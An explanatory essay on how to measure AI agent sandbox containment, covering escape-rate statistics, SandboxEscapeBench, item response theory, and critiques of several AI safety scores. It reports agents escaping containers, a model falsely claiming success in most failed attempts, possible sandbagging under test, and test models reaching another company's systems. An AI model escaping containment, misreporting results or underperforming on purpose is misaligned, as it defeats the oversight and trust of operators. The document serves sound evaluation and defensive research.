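P(escape | agent, budget, environment, weaknesses present)

Changing anything to the right of the bar can change the rate, including the budget, which is easy to overlook. Researchers usually set the budget in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that the success rate across many tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in budget added a similar number of percentage points. Individual weaknesses may not follow this pattern. An agent that never escapes with 100,000 tokens may still escape with more.

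The chance of escape also depends on the number of tries. An agent with a 20% chance of escaping per try has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of escaping at least once in five independent tries. A tester could correctly report either figure, but an operator whose agent can retry after a failure should care about the second.

The weaknesses in a test container matter most when somebody quotes the escape rate out of context. Suppose a tester deliberately leaves a weakness in a container, and the agent escapes in 80% of tries. If one in 200 of an operator's containers has the same weakness, the chance that a randomly chosen container has it and the agent escapes through it is 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.4%. The agent might also find another way out, which the test didn't measure. The 80% mainly describes the agent, while the 1 in 200 depends on how well the operator maintains the containers.

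### What a clean result rules out

Seeing no escapes doesn't mean that the escape rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no escapes in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails to escape in a test of five tries, the 95% upper confidence limit on its escape rate is 45%. An agent that escapes 45% of the time would still fail all five tries in about one of every twenty such tests.

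| Clean tries | Upper limit on the escape rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If an agent never escapes in n tries, and n is large, the upper limit on its escape rate is close to 3/n. A tester therefore needs about 30,000 tries without an escape to support a limit of 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 tries if the agent escapes once.

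Making 30,000 tries independent may be a bigger obstacle than paying for them. Many of the tries by Marchand and colleagues cost about a dollar with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so 30,000 would cost roughly $30,000. But copies of one model have the same knowledge, so their tries aren't fully independent. If the model lacks knowledge of a certain kind of flaw, it may miss that flaw in all 30,000 tries, and the next version may find it on its first try.

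An agent's failure to escape is also weak evidence of containment if the agent didn't try. GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before the budget ran out in 92% of its failures, while Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early. A model may also *sandbag*, or deliberately perform worse than it can, perhaps because it has recognised that it is being tested. The tester records a failure in all of these cases.

### Security cannot be observed

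Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a larger sample would not solve the problem. One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack may still come. For example, Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but no number of years without trouble can refute the prediction that somebody will eventually guess such a password.

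It follows that nobody can refute a claim that some protection is necessary. To refute "no sandbox is secure without its own kernel", for example, someone would have to show that a sandbox without its own kernel is secure, and nobody can observe that. Researchers who find new attacks can add protections to the list of supposed necessities, but no finding would justify removing one.

Even the weaker claim that "a separate kernel improves security" is hard to test. If sandboxes with and without a separate kernel had equally good records, defenders of the claim could still say that the extra layer matters only once another has failed, that attackers found an easier route, or that attacks were too rare for a difference to show.

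This is a problem for isolation ratings, which rank protections largely on the strength of such claims. Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a protection should make a visible difference. "Containers need a second kernel" states no such conditions, so it can't be tested. A testable version would be that a particular agent, with a particular budget, escapes less often from a container with a particular flaw when gVisor is in place. Equal escape rates in a large enough test would count against that claim. An escape rate is measured under conditions like these, and the budget also sets a time limit. The password prediction had no time limit, so it couldn't be refuted.

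*Guarantees in Security* (2024) accepts that security claims are never final and proposes that they evolve through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories did. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) suggest that evaluators could treat a test environment as effectively secure if an agent told to cheat has spent, for example, $10,000 without compromising it. They call spending a coarse proxy, not a guarantee.

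These replies work fairly well for claims about an agent that somebody has tested, but they don't remove Herley's asymmetry for the next model, which is often the one an operator is about to run.

### An instrument with planted weaknesses

Marchand and colleagues presented SandboxEscapeBench, a test developed mainly at AISI, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It has 18 tasks. In each, the researchers leave a known weakness in the container set-up and run the container inside a virtual machine, which still confines the agent if it escapes the container. A file in the virtual machine, outside the container, holds a secret string. The researchers tell the agent that it is in a container and that its goal is to fetch the string. No monitoring system intervenes.

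Every task in SandboxEscapeBench has a known working solution, so a failure can't mean that the task was impossible. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents can exploit weaknesses, not how often real containers have them. Marchand and colleagues caution against reading the results as the likelihood of a compromise in a defended system. They also ran a version with hints that identified the weakness. The hints helped a great deal at small budgets, which suggests that much of the early work is finding the weakness.

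The best of the first models tested escaped in about half of their attempts, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, tested later with up to 100 million, escaped in 84%. Because the token budget also changed, the difference doesn't measure progress in models alone.

Even the researchers who built the environments didn't know all the weaknesses in them. During development, models found four unintended ways out, which the researchers then closed. The last condition in the escape rate, the set of weaknesses in the environment, is therefore partly unknown even in a carefully controlled test.

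A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional experienced in container escapes would need. Two more experts then rated the tasks without seeing the first ratings. The experts' agreement was 0.816 out of a possible 1, far higher than that of CVSS users on the Scope question. Each pair of experts gave the same rating to 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks, and their ratings never differed by more than two levels.

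Agreement is different from *validity*, the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. The researchers also published an estimated solving time for each task, and the times for tasks with different ratings overlap.

| Rating | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | Two at about 10 minutes, one at 20 to 30 minutes |
| 3 | 7 | Two at about 30 minutes, two at 30 to 60 minutes, three at 1 to 2 hours |
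| 4 | 2 | One at 30 to 60 minutes, one at about an hour |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours each |

Three of the tasks rated 3 have the same time estimate as every task rated 5, and one task rated 4 has a shorter estimate than those three. This is partly because ratings under the scoring guide also depend on the kind of knowledge a task requires. Experts can apply these combined criteria consistently, but the resulting rating is not a measure of time. The times are also estimates, not records of professionals attempting the tasks.

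The agents' results didn't follow the order of the ratings either. All four models in the later runs did better on the tasks rated 5 than on those rated 4. Perhaps agents find different things hard than people do. Crashes may also be a reason, because agents sometimes crashed their own environment, which counts as a failure. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures involved a crash, and half of them were on the two tasks rated 4. Counting a crash as a failure makes sense if a crash would alert the operator, but a low escape rate may then reflect a fragile environment instead of a strong one.

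### What counts as an escape

A secret string makes a good target because the agent either has it or doesn't. Signs of an escape that are easier to check can mislead. For example, METR warns that some interfaces look open under gVisor but aren't. An agent's own report can also mislead. Marchand and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of the failures they examined from that model.

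A test that only checks whether the agent fetched a particular string will count an agent as contained even if it overloads the host or sends private data to a stranger. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend *canaries*, which are hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. If a canary appears in the agent's output, the agent has accessed something it shouldn't have. Placing canaries in several locations would catch some escapes that a single target misses, but not an agent that changes things without repeating what it read.

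OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under test had used supporting software to get out of a highly isolated environment and into another company's systems. Neither a host-boundary rating nor a test of planted container weaknesses covers such software.

### One scale for agents and environments

A single escape rate can't show whether the agent was capable or the environment was weak. The Rasch model, described earlier, separates the two by putting ability and difficulty on the same scale. Rearranging its formula gives the chance of escape, p:

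p = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

When an agent's ability equals the environment's difficulty, it escapes half the time. In an environment of difficulty 3, an agent of ability 1 escapes with probability p = 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%, and an agent of ability 4 escapes about 73% of the time.

| Agent's ability | Escape rate, difficulty 3 | Escape rate, difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2% |
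| 2 | 27% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 12% |
| 4 | 73% | 27% |

Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of escape by e (about 2.7). Moving an agent from the first environment to the second divides its odds by e² (about 7.4), whatever its ability.

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain which agents escaped which environments, so nobody has to set the difficulties by judgement. The agents don't all have to attempt the same environments, as long as the tests overlap enough. If the model held, old ratings would still be useful for a new agent, because a tester could estimate its ability from a few environments and calculate its chances of escaping the others.

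The method works worst for the environments that operators most want to rate, those that agents rarely or never escape. If no agent escapes, the estimated difficulty has no upper limit, because a higher difficulty always fits the results slightly better. Analysts can keep the estimate finite by assuming that some difficulties are likelier than others, but the result then depends partly on that assumption. When escapes are rare, each try also provides little information about difficulty. The amount is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of escaping. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so a try in the second case provides about 1/25 as much information.

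### How equal are the units?

*Measurement and Mind* discusses Fischer's proof that, under mild assumptions, the numbers in a Rasch model are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, which would make them an interval scale. But the proof concerns only the numbers, and a Rasch model can fit well even if the property they are meant to measure has only an order.

A change of notation shows how much of the spacing is convention. Replace each ability with A = exp(ability) and each difficulty with D = exp(difficulty). The formula becomes

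p = A / (A + D)

An ability of 4 and a difficulty of 3 become 54.6 and 20.1, and the prediction, 54.6 / (54.6 + 20.1), is still 73%. Every other prediction also stays the same, but the evenly spaced difficulties 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, which are unevenly spaced. Because both scales give the same predictions, no escape test could show which spacing is right. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of scale for a hidden factor is arbitrary.

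The odds of escape don't depend on that choice. If the model fits, "Moving to this environment divides the odds of escape by 7.4" is true in both notations, so a tester would do better to report that factor than to say that one environment is two units stronger.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, defend the Rasch model as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for chance. The agent and the environment are the two factors, and their effects on the log odds add up. They concede that no test can isolate the assumption that ability is a quantity, because any test also relies on the assumptions that only one ability matters and that the curve has the right shape. They consider this normal, since scientists never test a hypothesis on its own. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) argues more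 cautiously that a Rasch model could in principle provide conjoint measurement, but that fitting one doesn't automatically do so.

Critics also point to a paradox in which removing error turns an interval scale into an ordinal one, although better instruments ought to improve a measurement. Without any randomness, an agent would always escape from environments below its ability and never from those above it. The results would then form a Guttman scale, which gives only an order. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, insists that the paradox is genuine.

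This problem seems less damaging for escape tests than for exams. Psychologists usually treat the randomness in a student's answers as error that hides a stable ability. An agent's randomness is part of what the operator needs to know about, because the same model can take a different path each time it attempts a task. The odds of escape would therefore be worth measuring even if they reflected no underlying quantity. If an agent became perfectly predictable, the operator would need only a list of the environments it can escape.

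### Item response theory in AI evaluation

The Rasch model is the simplest model in *item response theory*. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) calls this theory the bedrock of current AI evaluation, though evaluators mostly apply it to test questions. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), for instance, uses it to compare three sets of questions whose scores are otherwise hard to compare.

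*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the Rasch model to look for faulty questions. If the model holds, AI systems that do well on one question should tend to do well on any other, so a question is suspect if the systems that do well on it tend to do badly on others. Testers could look for faulty environments the same way. An environment that crashes only when a capable agent attacks it would probably stand out.

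Tests on safety questions give some reason to doubt that a Rasch model would fit escapes. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The Rasch model assumes that success rises equally sharply with ability on every question, and they rejected this assumption on all eight. The sharpness, which they call *discrimination*, varied about tenfold within each benchmark. They therefore used a model that gives each question its own discrimination, a:

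p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

When two environments differ in discrimination, which one is stronger can depend on the agent. For example, environment A might have difficulty 3 and discrimination 2, while B has difficulty 3.5 and discrimination 0.5.

| Agent's ability | Escape rate from A | Escape rate from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 22% |
| 5 | 98% | 68% |

A is stronger than B against the first agent but weaker against the second. This could happen if escaping A requires knowledge that only capable agents have, while escaping B depends more on luck. B's higher difficulty means only that an agent needs more ability to escape B half the time than to escape A as often.

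A single ability also explained the safety results poorly, accounting for 47% of the variation between models, compared with 77% for three separate abilities. The eight benchmarks covered behaviours as different as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully, so a single ability might better explain results from tests of container escapes alone, though it might not if the tests also covered networks and credentials. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that statistical models that assume a single ability need careful checks that one ability drives the results.

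Item response theory can also help detect sandbagging, because an agent that fails to escape easy environments but escapes hard ones has an improbable record. With a check of this kind, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught at least 80% of the models they had instructed to hold back on only some questions, but also wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary models. The check is less useful against an agent that holds back everywhere, because that agent looks less capable overall. Detecting it would require an earlier result from when the agent was not holding back.

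This takes a lot of data. Even with 192 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to add assumptions about likely values to get stable estimates. Without those assumptions, the 25 questions on one benchmark with the highest estimated discrimination in one half of the models kept only 28% of it in the other half. SandboxEscapeBench's published results cover 13 models, with about five tries per task. That might be enough to place its 18 tasks on a rough Rasch scale, but probably not to estimate each task's discrimination separately.

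## How have numerical scores for other AI safety properties fared?

Escape tests are so new that few organisations have relied on their results for long. Four scores for other AI safety properties have a longer record. They are based, respectively, on features of an agent, experts' letter grades, counts of unsafe answers, and classes of attacker.

Wallach and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, offer a way to compare them. They argue that evaluators of generative AI have the same problem as political scientists who measure democracy, because the property is abstract, people disagree about what it means, and nobody can observe it directly. They therefore borrow a procedure from political science that starts from a *background concept*, the loose and often conflicting meanings people attach to a word such as "safety".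 *Systematisation* turns this into an explicit definition. *Operationalisation* turns the definition into an instrument, such as a set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators then apply the instrument, check whether the measurements are valid, and revise the definition or the instrument if they aren't.

They complain that AI evaluators often go straight from the background concept to the instrument without first writing down a definition. If a result then looks wrong, nobody can tell whether the test is bad or people meant different things by the word. A written definition also lets people who couldn't build the test, such as lawyers or the people a system affects, object to what it is meant to measure.

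### AIVSS and the features of an agent

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, designed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to add the risks of agents to CVSS scores. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced the current version in March. An assessor starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score, then rates ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tools, memory and ability to modify itself. Each feature is absent (0), partial (0.5) or full (1). The assessor then calculates the score in two steps.

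Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.5 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker slowly shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, the ratings add up to 6.5, an exploit exists and nothing mitigates the flaw. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, so the AIVSS score is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1. The flaw's severity rises from "low" to "high", mostly because of the agent's features.

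Nearly every step of this calculation treats ordered categories as quantities. Giving "partial" a value of 0.5 makes two partial features equal to one full one. Adding the ratings lets a point for memory offset a point for autonomy. The two multipliers are also numbers attached to ordered descriptions, and the formula starts from a CVSS score, which has no unit. The table shows three of OWASP's examples recalculated with "partial" worth 0.25, a value that keeps the three ratings in the same order.

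| Example | CVSS | Full and partial features | Score, partial = 0.5 | Score, partial = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that spread between agents | 7.1 | 6 full, 4 partial | 9.4, critical | 9.1, critical |
| An agent impersonates somebody | 7.4 | 7 full, 1 partial | 9.3, critical | 9.2, critical |
| False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 6 full, 3 partial | 9.2, critical | 8.9, high |

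The top two swap places, and the water example drops out of the critical band. OWASP acknowledges part of this problem, telling users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat two scores in the same band as equivalent. But it also tells them that a difference across a band boundary is meaningful, and here an arbitrary 0.5 determines whether the water example is rated "critical" or "high".

OWASP has not yet reported how often two assessors agree, and its examples suggest they may not. Under the scoring rules, an agent that can generate or execute code scores a full 1 for self-modification. In the example about misused tools, the agent executes code but scores 0.5. In another example, an agent that only draws on a poisoned database scores 1.

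There is slightly more evidence on validity. In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors to rank the ten risks by severity. They ranked goal manipulation among the three most severe, but its worked example has the lowest score of the ten. This doesn't refute the formula, because each example describes a single incident and the contributors were ranking whole categories, but it doesn't support the formula much either. OWASP also overstates the survey's independence by calling it an external check, because the respondents had worked on the project.

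The protection around an agent affects the score mainly through the mitigation factor, which has three values. The lowest is 0.67, so even perfect containment could only reduce a score by a third. But any mitigation that counts as strong keeps the score at or below 6.7, which is "medium", however bad the flaw. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and intends to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work.

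### Letter grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of flaws. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers about nine companies up to 3 June and sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American college scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores.

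| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66, C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28, C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01, C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32, D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88, D- |
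| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87, D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65, F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47, F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33, F |

Letter grades are ordinal, so averaging them requires assuming how far apart they are. The college grade-point system makes the gap between an F and a D- more than twice the gap between a D- and a D, and nobody has shown that the gaps between safety practices follow the same proportions.

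In this case, though, the order hardly depends on the numbers. Anthropic's published grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. All three beat the other six companies in every domain. These comparisons require no arithmetic on the domain grades and hold however the domains are weighted. Ranking the other six requires assuming that a D in one domain is worth the same as a D in another and that the domains have equal weight. Under those assumptions, any numbers that keep the letters in order give the same ranking as the institute's, with one exception. Alibaba Cloud matches Z.ai in five domains and beats it in governance, yet Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 higher. This can happen because the published letters omit the decimals in the underlying scores.

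The overall letter grades are less reliable than the companies' ranking. The institute appears to round scores down, so a 2.66 becomes a C+ even though it is much closer to 2.7, the value of a B-. Rounding to the nearest grade would raise the grades of six of the nine companies and cut the number of failing companies from three to one. The institute's report also gives OpenAI two different grades, a C in its tables and a C+ in its text.

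The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it can measure how much they disagreed. An average of 2.0 could come from two Cs or from an A and an F. The reviewers' comments show some disagreement about governance. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted no reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain would indicate the spread without revealing who gave which grade.

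Validity is the harder problem. The Future of Life Institute leaves part of Wallach and colleagues' definition step to each reviewer, who decides what matters most within a domain. The institute also admits that it has trouble telling poor safety practice from poor disclosure. Google DeepMind raised a similar objection in July 2025, telling the *Guardian* that an earlier edition had not taken all of its safety work into account. Some indicators are also debatable as measures of safety. One rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, although a careful company could reasonably disagree with that call.

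### Counting unsafe answers

AILuminate, a chatbot benchmark from the non-profit consortium MLCommons, uses a more concrete measure, the number of answers that break a written standard. Testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The standard was written before the test, as Wallach and colleagues recommend, and defines 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Specially trained language models judge the answers, and people check a small share of the judgements. MLCommons keeps 12,000 prompts per language private for official tests, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

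The resulting rate is on a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that one chatbot breaks the standard twice as often as another. Like any measurement of this kind, the comparison applies only to the prompts and judges used.

The grades also depend on the choice of *reference system*. MLCommons combines the two safest small, openly available models it tested into this system and compares other chatbots with it, according to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

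| Grade | Rate of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference system's |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's |
| Very good | Less than 0.5 times the reference system's |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of answers |

Comparing rates by their ratio is legitimate, but the cutoffs of 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate don't mark any particular change for users, and the reference can move. If a chatbot breaks the standard in 1.2% of answers and the reference system does so in 1%, the chatbot is graded "good". If better small models later brought the reference down to 0.3%, the same chatbot would be graded "poor", although it was exactly as safe as before and its own rate was still 1.2%.

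Even a small error rate among the judges can change a grade. Suppose they catch every violation but also wrongly flag 1% of acceptable answers. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 2% and a reference system with a true rate of 0.5% would then appear to have rates of about 3% and 1.5%. The ratio between them would fall from 4 to about 2, which would raise the chatbot's grade from "poor" to "fair". No chatbot could be graded "excellent", because the false alarms alone would push its measured rate above 0.1%.

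The number of prompts also limits how finely the grades can separate systems. If the prompts are a random sample of the relevant kind, a chatbot that breaks the standard 120 times in 12,000 answers has a true violation rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%, with 95% confidence. If the prompts are spread evenly over the 12 hazards, each hazard gets 1,000. Ten violations in 1,000 answers are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With a reference rate of 1%, that range includes both "good" and "fair" grades.

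In the first English results, MLCommons graded 4 systems "very good", 8 "good", 2 "fair" and 1 "poor". Two of Mistral's models went from "fair" to "good" when MLCommons tested them with a filter on their output. The grades for the unfiltered models would therefore have been wrong for people using the filtered versions, much as a sandbox product's rating can be wrong for a particular configuration.

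Low rates may not mean fewer harmed users, because the prompts are artificial and each conversation ends after one answer, so the test doesn't cover users who persist. MLCommons has also drafted a benchmark that measures how much worse systems do when prompts use *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting round a model's safety training. This is closer to the problem of an agent trying to escape, because someone is working against the protection. MLCommons says in its notes on the draft that the judges' error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

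### Naming the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and that a thief could copy. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, is defined by the strongest class of attacker that a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker to be stopped | People | Time | Budget |
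|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, in a routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The numbers 1 to 5 are ordinal. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL1 to SL2 and a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3, so the steps are not equal even as multiples of money. The scheme's advantage is that its definitions include the threat model. An SL3 rating means that ten skilled people with a million dollars cannot usually steal the weights, while a 3 on *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*'s scale implies no comparable prediction.

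The classes should also be roughly nested, since a large state agency can do most of what a criminal gang can. Insiders fit this nesting poorly because a disgruntled employee may already have access that a foreign agency would spend months trying to get. A company could conceivably stop the agency and still lose its weights to the employee.

A company could check a claim by paying a team with the stated people, time and money to attempt a theft. This is affordable at SL2, where ninety independent attempts at $10,000 each would cost $900,000. If all ninety failed, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 3.3%. At SL3 the same number of attempts would cost $90 million. At SL5 a single attempt could cost a billion dollars and require methods that no contractor has. Testers can save money by giving the team a head start, such as an employee's account, and testing one stage of the attack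 at a time, but they then have to argue that the stages combine as expected.

For the higher levels, the practical alternative is to check whether a company has the security measures that Nevo and colleagues recommend for each one. Those recommendations rest largely on expert judgement, and having all the measures is weaker evidence of security than having withstood the attacker. The Future of Life Institute reports that its reviewers thought Google DeepMind's use of RAND's levels was sound, but the institute doesn't grade how well companies protect their weights because they rarely disclose enough.

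The attacker descriptions that anchor the levels can also become outdated. RAND based them on what people could do with a given sum in 2024. The Future of Life Institute cites work in which Anthropic's Mythos found unknown flaws and wrote working exploits for as little as $50 a run. At that price, an amateur with $1,000 could pay for twenty runs, so stopping "an amateur" is probably harder than it was. Any claim to have reached a level needs a date and a statement of which AI models the attacker may use.

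### The same steps for containment

A team measuring containment strength could follow Wallach and colleagues' procedure as follows.

| Stage | Containment strength |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Whatever people mean by a "strong" sandbox: hard to escape, hard to set up wrongly, little damage if it fails |
| Explicit definition | The chance that a stated agent, with a stated budget and told to get out, affects or reads something outside stated bounds |
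| Instrument | One fixed configuration, repeated tries, secret strings in several places, records kept outside the sandbox, and a rule for crashes |
| Measurement | For example, 3 escapes in 300 tries |

The definition leaves out part of the background concept, and the team has to decide whether that matters. If "strong" mainly means hard to misconfigure, testing the agent won't measure it. The team could instead ask twenty engineers to set up each sandbox for the same job, and count how many leave the host's files open to the agent. One product might do better on the escape test and another on the engineers' test. Both results could be right because the tests measure different things, which a single isolation rating would hide.

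Wallach and colleagues also draw on several kinds of validity from the social sciences. An instrument has *content validity* if it covers the whole definition. A search for one secret string on the host would miss attacks on strangers. *Convergent validity* means that different measures of the same thing agree, which the taxonomy's documentation-based scores and its probe sometimes don't. *Discriminant validity* means that the score hasn't picked up something else, such as how easily each sandbox crashes. Testing *predictive validity* would require records of what happened when people used the sandboxes.

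*Consequential validity* concerns what happens once people rely on the score. A vendor that wants a rating of 4 might replace a carefully restricted container with a microVM and leave the network open, because buyers compare products by their host boundary. The rating would rise even though an agent could do more harm. People designing a rating forget this check most easily, since nothing goes wrong until they publish the rating.

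### The case for rough scores

Defenders of public scores can accept most of these objections and still think the scores are worthwhile. Peter Mattson of MLCommons, quoted in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), wanted grades that a non-expert "can actually understand and reason with". Few buyers would read a report on 12 hazards if its first page didn't indicate whether they should worry. MLCommons acknowledges that this simplicity has drawbacks, and its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* tells readers not to rely on the benchmark alone.

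Scores may also change what companies do. When the winter edition of the AI Safety Index came out, Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in the index's survey for the first time. Their answers gave the public information it wouldn't otherwise have had, such as how they treat whistleblowers. Five of the nine companies answered again in 2026, although xAI dropped out. Answering the survey is itself an indicator in the index, so this is reasonable evidence that companies do what raises their scores, at least when it takes little effort.

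The evidence is weaker for expensive changes. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but it also had new leadership, and laws in Europe and several American states were about to require more disclosure. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. They might have gone further without the index, but there is no group of ungraded companies to compare them with.

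The claim that scores expose gaps has better support. The institute's reviewers found that no company had run trials on its graded flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause harm. They also found that OpenAI's outside testers finished only after the model had been used broadly inside the company. A regulator or journalist can act on either finding without knowing whether OpenAI deserves a C or a C+. AIVSS can be useful in the same way. Its goal-manipulation example has a low CVSS score and a high uplift, so OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy and memory before spending much effort on the flaw itself.

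In all these cases, the useful part is the detail collected to produce the score. A grade may still be what gets people to collect and read that detail, which is a decent reason to publish one. Sandboxes could benefit from the same attention. For example, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found a product running long-outdated isolation software, which its developers can update without waiting for a better scale.

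## Which risk decisions can a rating support?

Operators can decide to remove outdated isolation software without a score, but they face harder decisions about which tasks may run in which environments, how much to spend on protection, and how much usefulness to give up for it. Some of these decisions require only a ranking of environments from weakest to strongest, while others require probabilities.

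| Decision | What the operator needs to know | Does an isolation rating supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce a minimum, such as "at least a virtual machine" | Which environments are at or above the line | Yes, if the order is sound |
| Choose an environment that is at least as good on every protection | The order on each protection | Yes, when such an environment exists |
| Decide where the minimum should be | How likely an escape is at each level, and what it would cost | No |
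| Divide a security budget | How much each upgrade reduces the chance of a loss | No |
| Trade protection against usefulness | The same, plus the value of the agent's work | No |

### Minimum requirements

Security guidance relies heavily on minimum requirements. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Recommendations for Securing Cloud Containers* (2021) tells operators to isolate containers using physical or virtual machines and to group containers with the same security needs. The British government's *Cloud security guidance* says organisations processing untrusted or very sensitive data may need more confidence in the separation. Such advice depends only on the order of the levels, so renumbering them in the same order would not change it.

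The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The advice includes two four-level scales, described in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The network scale starts at unrestricted access and ends at no external access, with the model hosted locally. The compute scale starts with the agent sharing a machine with other work, without isolation, and ends with it running on dedicated hardware. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment with pre-downloaded tools the most robust choice.

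An operator could require at least level 3 on both scales, which would admit 4 of the 16 combinations. Requiring a total of at least 6 would also admit dedicated hardware with a network only one level above unrestricted. With separate minimums, the operator doesn't have to assume that a step on one scale is equal to a step on the other.

A rating that only ranks environments is enough to enforce a minimum strength, but not to determine whether that minimum is high enough. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which concluded from a test that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Virtual machines may still be stronger than containers, but a rule requiring "at least a virtual machine" is too weak for such an agent, even though it is easy to enforce.

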